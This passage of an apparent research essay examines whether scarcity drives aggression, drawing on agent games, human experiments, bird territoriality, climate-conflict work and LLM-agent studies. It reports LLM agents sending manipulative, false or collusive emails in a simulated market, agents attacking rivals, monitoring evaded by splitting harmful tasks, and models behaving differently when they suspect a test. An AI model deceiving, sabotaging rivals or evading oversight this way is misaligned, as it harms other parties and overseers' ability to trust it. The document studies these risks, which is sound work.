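Participants also said what they expected their partner to do. Among those who expected to lose money, 93 per cent in the poor area and 69 per cent in the better one destroyed money themselves. Among those who did not expect a loss, 22 per cent did so in the poor area and 7 per cent in the better one. These percentages imply that about as many people expected an attack in the poor area (15) as in the better one (16). Scarcity therefore went with a greater readiness to do harm, whatever people expected, and not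 with greater fear of others.

People in the poor area also cooperated about as much as those in the better area. In a second game, each person could put money into a fund that benefited a group of three. People in the poor area contributed an average of 4.73 dollars out of 10 and those in the better area 4.45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So in people too, harming others and using a common resource selfishly are separate behaviors, and a measure of one does not reliably predict the other.

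The Namibian result resembles the finding of Leibo and colleagues that agents attack more when apples are scarce, and in both studies the shortage had lasted long enough to shape behaviour. But the agents in Gathering learned to attack because it brought them more apples, while the herders paid to do harm and gained nothing. The game of McKee and colleagues is a closer comparison, because an attacker loses a point and the rival stays in place. Selfish agents in that game learned to stop attacking. Nearly a third of the herders still chose to do harm, so people must have motives that these agents lack.

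*The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews many experiments with this kind of game. Saleh's (2020) study of Syrian refugees is the closest to a replication of the Namibian study. Refugees in camp districts with fewer facilities were more likely to destroy others' money, especially if the others came from different districts.

The review also shows that the set-up strongly affects destruction when scarcity plays no part. In the original version of the game, 8.5 per cent of choices were destructive when the victim would know who was responsible, and nearly 40 per cent when the loss might have been an accident. In another experiment, the money was described as the group's common property, and destruction fell almost to zero. Giving players something else to do also reduced it. This fits the suspicion that players in Gathering fired some of their shots because they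 had spare time and shooting carried no penalty.

Fear can have an even larger effect. Jeon and Mago describe a game in which players earn money over several rounds and can pay to put their partner out of action, which wipes out the partner's earnings and prevents retaliation. When only one player had this option, nobody used it. When both had it, the rate of destruction was 77.8 per cent.

Masumori and Ikegami's starvation test also gave both agents the ability to kill. Some of the attacks may therefore have been responses to the threat from the other agent rather than to the lack of food. One could check this by repeating the test with only one agent able to kill.

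Some real killings under scarcity do bring the killers a material benefit. Prediger and colleagues cite Miguel (2005), who found that murders of elderly women accused of witchcraft in rural Tanzania increased after floods and droughts. The killers were usually relatives, and the victims came from poor households. These killings resemble the expulsion laws in Rehm's smallest lake more than a fight between two rivals over apples. In that lake, a group that could not feed everyone considered which of its members to remove.

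### Studies in which scarcity did not increase harm

Other evidence from farming communities is mixed. Bartoš, in *Seasonal Scarcity and Sharing Norms*, tested the same Afghan farmers in a lean season and after the harvest. They shared as much in the lean season as after the harvest, but were considerably less willing to punish others to enforce sharing. If punishment counts as harm, scarcity reduced harm here. Comparing the same people across seasons avoids the main weakness of the Namibian study, although a few lean months are not the same as decades of poor pasture.

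Seasonal hunger can damage relations without leading to attacks. *The Material Basis of Cooperation* (2023) found that Tanzanian farmers trusted others less in the lean season. According to AgriLife Today's *Cheater, cheater* (2019), Billur Aksoy and Marco Palma found that scarcity did not significantly affect how much people cheated for their own benefit. Their participants also stopped favouring their own group when money was short, whereas the refugees in Saleh's study treated outsiders worse.

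Studies also disagree on whether scarcity makes people take more from a shared resource. In *Resource scarcity and democratic elections in commons dilemmas*, Gatiso, Vollan and Nuppenau (2015) report that forest users in Ethiopia cooperated less when trees were scarce. Prediger and colleagues cite a similar result from Colombia, but also two laboratory studies in which people took less under scarcity. Mohammadi and Yavari found a similar split among language models, only some of which broke the rules more often as power ran short.

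The psychological research on which Prediger and colleagues partly based their hypothesis should also be treated with caution. In *Replicating scarcity*, Collins describes a project that repeated 20 studies of how scarcity affects people's thinking, with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. Only four of the repeated studies produced a significant result, and six pointed in the opposite direction from the originals. Most of the studies weren't about harm, so they don't refute the Namibian finding, but they weaken the case for explaining it by a general "scarcity mindset".

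### When people can seize what they share

Perolat and colleagues found that agents preserved more apples when they could tag one another. *Can Violence Harm Cooperation?* (De Luca, Sekeris and Spengler, 2018) describes an experiment with 116 students that suggests the opposite. The students played in pairs, drawing points from a pool that partly regrew. In each round, a player could take a low amount, take a high amount, or seize the resource, an option given the neutral name "chance". Seizure destroyed part of the pool and divided the rest equally into two private stocks. In the control condition, it destroyed 60 per cent of the pool, so it was never worthwhile.

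When seizure was a realistic option, students cooperated less from the start, while the pool was still large and seizure was unlikely. According to the theory behind the experiment, two players can normally sustain restraint by threatening that if one takes too much, both will do so from then on. If both expect the pool to be seized eventually, the threat fails just before the seizure because there is no time left to carry it out. It then also fails in the round before that, and so on back to the first.

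Players followed the predicted path in 24 per cent of games when seizure was cheap, and in none of the control games. Most people therefore did not reason all the way through, but enough anticipated a fight to reduce cooperation overall.

The Q-learning agents do not anticipate a fight in this way, which may be why a weapon affected them differently. The rules also matter, because a time-out immediately leaves fewer harvesters in the orchard, while seizure ends the sharing altogether. The experiment also can't show that scarcity naturally leads to violence, because the researchers made seizure more destructive when the pool was large, so agents lost less by fighting over a small one.

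Safarzynska and Sylwestrzak (2021), in *Resource depletion and conflict*, tested how much such rules matter when whole groups fight. After each harvest, players voted on whether to attack another group and annex part of its resource. There were three versions:

- In the baseline, each side had an equal chance of winning.
- In "conflict-by-greed", the chance depended on the difference between the groups' resources, and players harvested less in order to improve their odds.
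- In "resource wars", it depended on how much each group spent on fighting, and groups were twice as likely to exhaust their resource as in the baseline.

Depletion encouraged conflict only in conflict-by-greed. A shortage can therefore affect fighting differently among the same kind of players, depending on what decides the winner. The apple games, with their time-out and fining beams, suggest that the effect of scarcity similarly depends on the rules of the game.

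### When animals defend food

Brown (1964) argued in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* that an animal should defend a resource only if it gains more from exclusive use than it loses by defending it. Later researchers developed this idea, known as economic defendability, into a prediction that defence should be most common when food is neither plentiful nor very scarce. When food is plentiful, an animal can eat its fill without chasing others away, and when food is very scarce, a territory yields too little to justify the effort. The earlier invented example, in which the loss from fighting is fixed, shows the same pattern.

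In *Economics of Feeding Territoriality in the Golden-Winged Sunbird*, Gill and Wolf (1975) measured the energy that these nectar-feeding birds use to defend territories in Kenya. In the figures usually quoted from their work, a bird uses about 400 calories an hour when resting, 1,000 when feeding and 3,000 when chasing intruders. It needs eight hours of feeding a day if each flower holds one microlitre of nectar, four hours at two microlitres and 2.7 hours at three. A territory owner spends about 0.28 hours a day on defence, which uses 728 calories more than resting for that time. Defence can raise the nectar in each flower from two microlitres to three.

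The middle row of the table uses these figures. The other two rows extend the calculation by assuming that defence always adds one microlitre and takes the same time.

| Nectar per flower without defence | Feeding time without defence | Feeding time with defence | Calories saved by feeding less | Net gain from defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microlitre | 8 hours | 4 hours | 2,400 | +1,672 |
| 2 microlitres | 4 hours | 2.7 hours | 800 | +72 |
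| 3 microlitres | 2.7 hours | 2 hours | 400 | −328 |

Defence stops being worthwhile when the flowers are already full, because the bird has little feeding time left to save. There is also a lower limit, which the calculation does not produce. When flowers are so poor that even an exclusive territory could not feed its owner in daylight hours, the bird does better to search elsewhere. Carpenter and MacMillen (1976) tested both limits with a Hawaiian honeycreeper, another nectar feeder, in *Threshold Model of Feeding Territoriality and Test with a Hawaiian Honeycreeper*, and their observations supported the model.

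Agents in Gathering did not learn to attack in the richest orchards, which matches the upper limit, but their beam use kept rising as apples became scarcer, contrary to the lower limit. Players cannot starve and have no other orchard to move to, so the game lacks the conditions that make a hungry bird give up its territory.

The small peak in Pasichnyk's attack rates at a middle level of scarcity looks more like the pattern in the birds, but it could be chance. The high aggression under abundance in *TerraLingua* fits the theory only if crowding caused it.

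The Namibian result need not contradict the theory either. Poor pasture may still be an intermediate level of resources for people whose herds survive on it. It is also doubtful that the theory applies, because the herders were not defending anything when they destroyed their partners' money.

### Resource shortage and armed conflict

War involves organised groups, and its causes are much harder to isolate than those of a choice in a game. Prediger and colleagues note that several studies find more conflict where resources are scarce, but that cause and effect are hard to separate in this research. A correlation between shortage and war could also arise because fighting destroys crops and drives farmers from their land, or because a weak government leaves a country both poor and violent.

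Single cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. De Luca and colleagues use Easter Island as an example of a society that cut down its trees and then fell into internal war, but they acknowledge that researchers still dispute the causes of the deforestation. If the usual account is right, overuse came before fighting, as in the commons game. However, the agents' fighting let the apples recover, while the island's trees did not.

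Many recent studies use changes in climate to test whether scarcity causes conflict, because a local war does not cause a drought. Their results long disagreed, so *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) collected the judgements of eleven experts with different views. The experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries, and their best estimates of its influence ranged from 3 to 20 per cent of conflict risk over the past century. They judged other causes to be much more important, including poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence. They estimated that 4 degrees of warming would bring about a 26 per cent chance of a substantial increase in conflict risk.

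In *Climate Change 2022: Impacts, Adaptation and Vulnerability*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly concluded with high confidence that factors other than climate are the main drivers of existing violent conflicts within countries. It described the statistical link between these conflicts and extreme weather as weak.

Drought can cause scarcity by reducing harvests, but heat may also affect behaviour directly. Jeon and Mago report an experiment in which people in extreme heat were more likely to destroy others' money, although they had not lost any crops. Some of the modest influence that experts attribute to climate may therefore not be due to shortage. Their estimate also excludes shortages with other causes, such as overfishing or unequal access to land.

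This evidence fits simulations such as Mohammadi and Yavari's, in which supply was only one influence among several. It fits Gathering less well, because there a change in apple supply alone made players fire much more often. Gathering has no government, trade or history between groups, which the experts considered the most important factors.

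## What must hold for the results to apply outside the simulations

Someone who argues from these simulations that scarcity will lead people or AI agents to fight relies on four premises:

1. In the simulations, scarcity itself raised aggression, and not something that changed along with it.
2. What the researchers counted is aggression of the kind that matters outside the simulation.
3. The causes of aggression in the simulations are also at work in the setting that the argument is about.
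4. Nothing in that setting offsets those causes.

A person who is 80 per cent sure of each of the four premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41 per cent sure that all four hold. If one fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the simulations are no longer a reason to believe it. Whether the premises hold also depends on what the results are applied to, since a game can be a fair model of programs that compete for a server but a poor model of a war.

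### The 2017 headlines and Loukides's objection

The press took the results of Leibo and colleagues well beyond the game. HuffPost's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* mentioned them alongside warnings that AI could threaten human existence, and described them as an insight into the "psychology" of selfish machines. Quartz's *Google's AI got "highly aggressive" when competition got stressful* compared the agents' behaviour with human emotional responses. In their paper, Leibo and colleagues used "highly aggressive" to describe policies that fire the beam often. They also wrote that their agents have no internal variables that directly correspond to psychological factors such as trust or emotion.

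In *Artificial intelligence*, an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Loukides (2017) objected that the experiment shows "nothing at all". He argued that if a game allows players to fire lasers at each other, nobody should be surprised when a program does so, because it has no sense of guilt and no reason to invent a rule against shooting. He advised against giving AIs guns.

Having a weapon can't explain why the agents attacked more in some orchards than in others. They had the same beam in every orchard, but how often they fired it depended on how fast the apples grew back. In the richest orchards, they did not learn to attack at all.

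Loukides comes close to granting this himself. He writes that a computer would shoot only as part of an efficient strategy for winning, not out of reflex, fear or fun. So it matters when shooting is efficient, and the experiment partly shows this.

The objection is right that the available actions determine which conflicts can occur. The agents in the fishery of Piatti and colleagues had no means of attack. Selfish agents learned to use a beam that removed a rival, but gave up one that only fined it. An attack rate therefore depends on the rules of the game as well as on the agents and the supply.

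Loukides's advice is hard to apply to agents that use general tools. An agent that can delete files and send requests can delete a rival's files or flood a server the rival needs, even though nobody gave it a weapon. When asked to exploit the Gathering simulator, Gallego's language model likewise found a way to remove a rival without the beam.

Leaving out such actions also makes a simulation's results hard to correct afterwards. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests compensating for a simulation's limits with a safety factor, which should be larger for complex real-world settings. If agents attacked in 1 per cent of simulated runs, a factor of ten would mean planning for 10 per cent. But if the simulation has no action for the attack, the simulated rate is zero, and multiplying it by a safety factor cannot raise it.

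### Whether scarcity was the cause

The evidence that scarcity raised aggression is strongest for the agents that least resemble those in use today. In the game Gathering, Leibo and colleagues varied the supply of resources directly, and the payoffs suggest that most of the extra shots served a purpose.

The clearest result for language models is Rehm's voting experiment, in which describing a shortage raised support for expelling an agent. But the description also implied that expelling one agent would save the others. Claims about today's AI agents therefore have to rely on either good evidence from very simple learners or weaker evidence from language models.

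A simulated market comes closer to how companies might use AI agents. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, from August 2026, analyses 2,583 emails between language-model agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Their instructions were to run the business profitably and included nothing about honesty. A separate language model judged 12.6 per cent of the emails to be misaligned, meaning that they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion, such as price fixing.

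Agents with low stock had higher odds of sending such an email, but the estimate depends on the judge:

| Who labelled the emails | Odds ratio for low stock | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.36 | 0.94 to 1.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.31 | 0.90 to 1.92 |
| Only emails that all three judges flagged | 1.10 | 0.71 to 1.70 |

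If 12 per cent of an agent's emails are misaligned when it has enough stock, an odds ratio of 1.58 means about 18 per cent are misaligned when stock is low, and a ratio of 1.10 means about 13 per cent. Every interval except the main judge's includes 1, so those results are compatible with no effect.

Careless agents might both run out of goods and write unreliable emails, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because the ratio was still 1.51 when the researchers compared each agent with itself at other times. Busy periods could still cause an agent's shortages and its unreliable emails.

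In an exploratory breakdown, low stock was associated with much higher odds of manipulation (odds ratio 8.61, with a very wide interval of 2.60 to 39.15), but hardly at all with false claims (1.07) or with collusion and threats (0.86). The judges also disagreed mainly about how to interpret manipulation. Its definition includes artificial urgency, and an agent running out of stock has good reason to write urgently, so a judge may sometimes mistake real need for manipulation.

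Shortage of money showed no such link. The odds ratio for falling revenue was 0.85, but the interval of 0.28 to 2.45 is too wide to rule out an effect in either direction. Having recently received a misaligned email from the same agent was associated with odds 1.65 times as high, and that result held in every check. So in this market, other agents' behavior is a better-supported predictor than an agent's own stock level.

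### What the games count as aggression

A player who is hit in Gathering is off the map for a short time and misses some apples. Nobody is injured, and both players are back in place when the next episode starts. Fights between people can kill, including those who start them. The earlier calculation with a fixed penalty for fighting showed that even a small penalty can leave the attacker worse off when there is little to gain. The rise in beam use is therefore weak evidence about violence between people.

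The beam could reasonably stand for any means of removing a competitor, such as driving a neighbour's herd off a pasture, but the argument then applies only to conflicts in which doing so is easy and safe.

The beam is a better model of what AI agents could do to one another. Like the simulated agents, programs can't be injured, and a time-out is much like what happens when one program cancels another's job or occupies every connection to a shared server. When companies use language models as agents, other software carries out what the models write, so a command to cancel a rival's job cancels it even if the model is only producing words.

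AI agents can bring down a shared service by overloading it, without any attacks. A company that counted only attacks could conclude that its agents were safe while they made the service unusable.

### From programs to people

Leibo and colleagues give two descriptions of what their agents might represent. In the paper, they limit their model to the part of cooperation that arises "by habit" rather than from conscious deliberation, and they note that deep Q-learning belongs to a class of methods that is a leading theory of how animals form habits. In their summary for general readers, they call the agents an approximation to *homo economicus*, the rational, self-interested actor of economic theory.

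Neither description fits a group of people deciding whether to raid their neighbours, because they would think about what the other side intends and how it might respond. According to TechCentral's *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us* (2017), Leibo said that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer each other's intent. Fear of a partner's intentions strongly affected the human players in the experiments that Jeon and Mago reviewed. The apple games leave out this fear.

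Like the apple-gathering agents, people can gain by removing a competitor for something scarce. The simulation shows that trial and error is enough to discover this and act on it, without planning or malice. It demonstrates one way conflict could arise, but it doesn't show how often conflict between people arises that way.

Language models can discuss intentions and give human-sounding reasons, so they may seem better stand-ins for people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people who had played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a network. The researchers then studied in more detail the model whose level of cooperation was closest to the human level. Cooperation among its agents fell at first and then levelled off, as it had among the people. Some of this agreement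 is due to choosing the closest of nine models.

Individual behaviour matched less well. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average (standard deviation 17 percentage points), while the agents cooperated in 29 per cent (standard deviation 7 points). The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had done.

The agents' cooperation rates vary less than people's, which matters for conflict because a few people can start a fight. If both distributions were bell-shaped, about 36 of 625 human players would cooperate in fewer than a tenth of rounds, compared with about 2 of 625 agents. A simulation could therefore match the average human cooperation rate and still badly underestimate conflict. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) raises the same concern about language models in general, which tend to give the most probable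 response and so miss much of the variety among people.

Studying scarcity makes this problem worse. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that a model can behave plausibly for the wrong reasons and then fail when conditions change. A shortage is such a change, so agents that resemble people when food is plentiful may not when it runs out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats such simulated societies as a source of hypotheses and preliminary tests, not as a substitute for field experiments.

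### From trained players to AI agents in use

The results are hard to apply to AI agents because the Gathering players learned to attack over thousands of episodes in which attacks brought them more apples. A language model that a company deploys has not normally had that kind of practice. Language models are also poor copies of people, but that doesn't matter when the results are applied to AI agents.

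Competition could have a similar effect without further training if users keep switching to whichever model earns the most. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated the effects of such switching in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told six models to maximise their own points. When each game lasted a single round, the five newer models defected almost every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. As simulated users moved to higher-earning models, the more cooperative models disappeared and everyone's payoffs fell.

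Players in these games cannot remove one another, so defecting is not an attack. But the same process would favour a model that removed its rivals if doing so earned its users more.

### Contracts, reputation and other missing restraints

The apple games have few of the arrangements that normally restrain conflict between people, such as agreements and governments. Designers can build some of these restraints into the systems AI agents work in.

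Tewolde and colleagues added four of them to their games. With repetition, the same partners play again and again. With reputation, partners change every round, but each model can see how its current partner behaved before. With mediation, a model can let a third party choose its move according to a plan that everyone knows in advance. With a contract, the players agree on payments that depend on what each does. The table gives payoffs on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 100, where everyone cooperates.

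| Arrangement | All models equally common | After users move to higher-earning models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with the record of past partners too | 23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

Competition between models made cooperation rarer unless the rules included repeated interaction, mediation or contracts. Under those rules, competition made cooperation almost universal because the models that cooperated earned more. The models mostly explained their choices by self-interest, so the arrangements did not depend on concern for others.

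The invented payoffs for Gathering show how a contract could prevent attacks. Attacking a peaceful rival raised a player's harvest from 3.0 to 5.0 apples. Suppose both players agree that anyone who attacks a peaceful player must give it three apples. The attacker is left with 2.0, less than it would have had in peace. A peaceful player that is attacked ends up with 3.5, more than the 2.5 it would get by fighting back. With this or any other transfer above two apples, peace is the better choice whatever the rival does.

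*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proves a more general result for selfish learners. If the players can choose from a rich enough range of contracts, every equilibrium in which they all act rationally at each stage gives the highest possible total reward. The proof assumes that all players see the full state of the game, but the Gathering players saw only part of the map.

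A contract also needs someone to enforce it. In the vending-machine market, agents kept only about a third of the 525 verifiable promises they made to send money or goods.

The evidence on reputation is mixed. Reputation was the weakest of the four arrangements tested by Tewolde and colleagues. However, *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) reports that reputation and gossip kept cooperation going where it otherwise collapsed. According to *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), that system relies on including some altruistic agents from the start. About 90 per cent of the gossip was positive, so it may not be much use as a warning.

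Property rights would remove much of the reason to attack. If each agent has a share of a server that no other agent can use, removing a rival frees nothing for the attacker. Being able to leave also reduces the reason to attack. In the invented example, attacking a peaceful rival yields 5.0 apples in 30 steps, so an agent that could collect 0.17 apples per step elsewhere would do better to go there. An AI agent may have such an alternative if a second company sells the same computing service, but not if the shortage affects every supplier.

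Monitoring can identify an attacker, whereas the Gathering players could not tell afterwards who had attacked. But monitoring is less reliable when many agents share the work. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a case in which monitoring by Anthropic, which develops Claude, failed because someone had deliberately divided harmful tasks among several agents.

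Developers also train language models not to cause harm, which may be why five of the eight models in the starvation test never attacked. But training each agent to be safe doesn't guarantee that a group of them will be. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports that groups of safety-trained agents found solutions that were more effective but less ethical. Those agents were working together towards a common goal, so the finding doesn't show that they would attack competitors.

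### When the rival is a copy

Many AI agents run on the same model, a situation with no close parallel among people. An agent that expects its rival to reason exactly as it does can't hope to attack while the rival stays peaceful, so it has to choose between peace for both and war for both.

Suppose that the rival makes the same choice with probability b. If both players in the Gathering example are peaceful and one considers attacking, it can expect

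2.5b + 5.0(1 − b)

apples. This is less than the 3.0 it gets in peace only if b is above 0.8. Larger groups need even more similarity. If each of eleven rivals independently makes the same choice with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all of them do is only 31 per cent.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models respond to similarity in this way. They told nine models playing a Prisoner's Dilemma how similar their partner was to them, from 0 to 100 per cent, and collected ten answers at each level. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70 per cent of its answers when the stated similarity was 80 per cent, and fell back to zero at higher levels. Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players.

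Similarity between agents is an uncertain safeguard. In the starvation test, agents killed one another even though they all ran on GPT-4o. In the vending-machine market, agents were no more honest with models from their own developer than with other models. Kundu and colleagues found that the Gemini and Claude models they tested responded to similarity scores that were only random noise, so a dishonest agent might be able to exploit a partner by claiming to resemble it.

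### When a model suspects a game or a test

A simulation is also a poor guide if models act differently because they know or suspect that it isn't real. The direction of the error is hard to predict. A model may attack more freely in a game because nobody gets hurt, as people do when they play shooting games. But in the starvation test, which was very small, GPT-4o attacked less often when its prompt mentioned a game.

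*SayDo* (2026), a study of language models that control simulated robots, checked the models' visible reasoning during hazardous tasks for suspicion that they were being tested. Signs of suspicion appeared in 19 per cent of the tasks with a single answer and in 6 per cent of those where the model kept control of the robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes when its reasoning showed suspicion and in 39 per cent when it did not. The two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed suspicion.

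If the suspicion caused the difference, simulations underestimate unsafe behaviour, but the error might be small. If DeepSeek's model suspected a test in one episode out of five, its overall rate of unsafe behaviour would be 36 per cent instead of 39. The most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests, in which case the model might have refused them anyway. In one episode, a model wrote that the evaluation was simulated and that refusing might be correct, but then carried out the dangerous instruction.

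It is also difficult to measure whether a model suspects it is being tested. *Propensity Inference* (2026) used language models to search transcripts for signs of suspicion and checked the results by hand. For every model outside the Claude family, the apparent cases were either mistaken or ambiguous. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it, so a transcript that shows no suspicion doesn't prove that the model believed the situation was real.

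### What the results suggest about power-seeking

Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to seek power even if nobody rewards them for it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Agents with very different goals may all try to get resources, because resources are useful for so many purposes. This idea is known as instrumental convergence.

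The agents in Gathering were not rewarded for power, for winning or for harming anyone, yet they learned to remove rivals because this brought them more apples. This small example supports the claim that agents can learn to compete as a means to another end.

Gathering does not test the broader claim, because every agent had the same goal. Players also can't build up power in Gathering, since removed rivals always return and each episode starts afresh. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence often can't predict what an agent will do, because it leaves many of the agent's options unranked. On this argument, it predicts better when an agent has the chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. The single armed agent in the orchard of Perolat and colleagues came closest to that position, and it took control of an area and drove the others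 out.

Both Gathering players also learned in the same way and at the same pace. *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, examines whether AI systems that learn faster than people would compete with them by default. Harris, who worked on those experiments, considers their set-up a useful model of the long run but not of the transition to it. We can learn even less about that transition from two equal learners.

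The Gathering agents were also wholly selfish. In the invented payoff table, an attacker gains 2.0 apples and its rival loses 2.5. If an agent values each of the rival's apples at a fraction a of its own, an attack is worth 2.0 − 2.5a to it, so attacking remains worthwhile until a reaches 0.8. Wang and colleagues trained agents with a at 0.5, and these cooperated more than selfish agents in their version of the game, so how much concern is needed must depend on the details.

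AI agents in use also have another kind of mixed aim, because they pursue a user's goal but developers train them to refuse certain actions. An agent that reliably refused to sabotage others would not attack them however scarce the resource became, but one that weighed the drawbacks of sabotage against its benefits might attack once the shortage was severe enough. Experiments with wholly selfish agents can't show which of these two agents an AI system would resemble.
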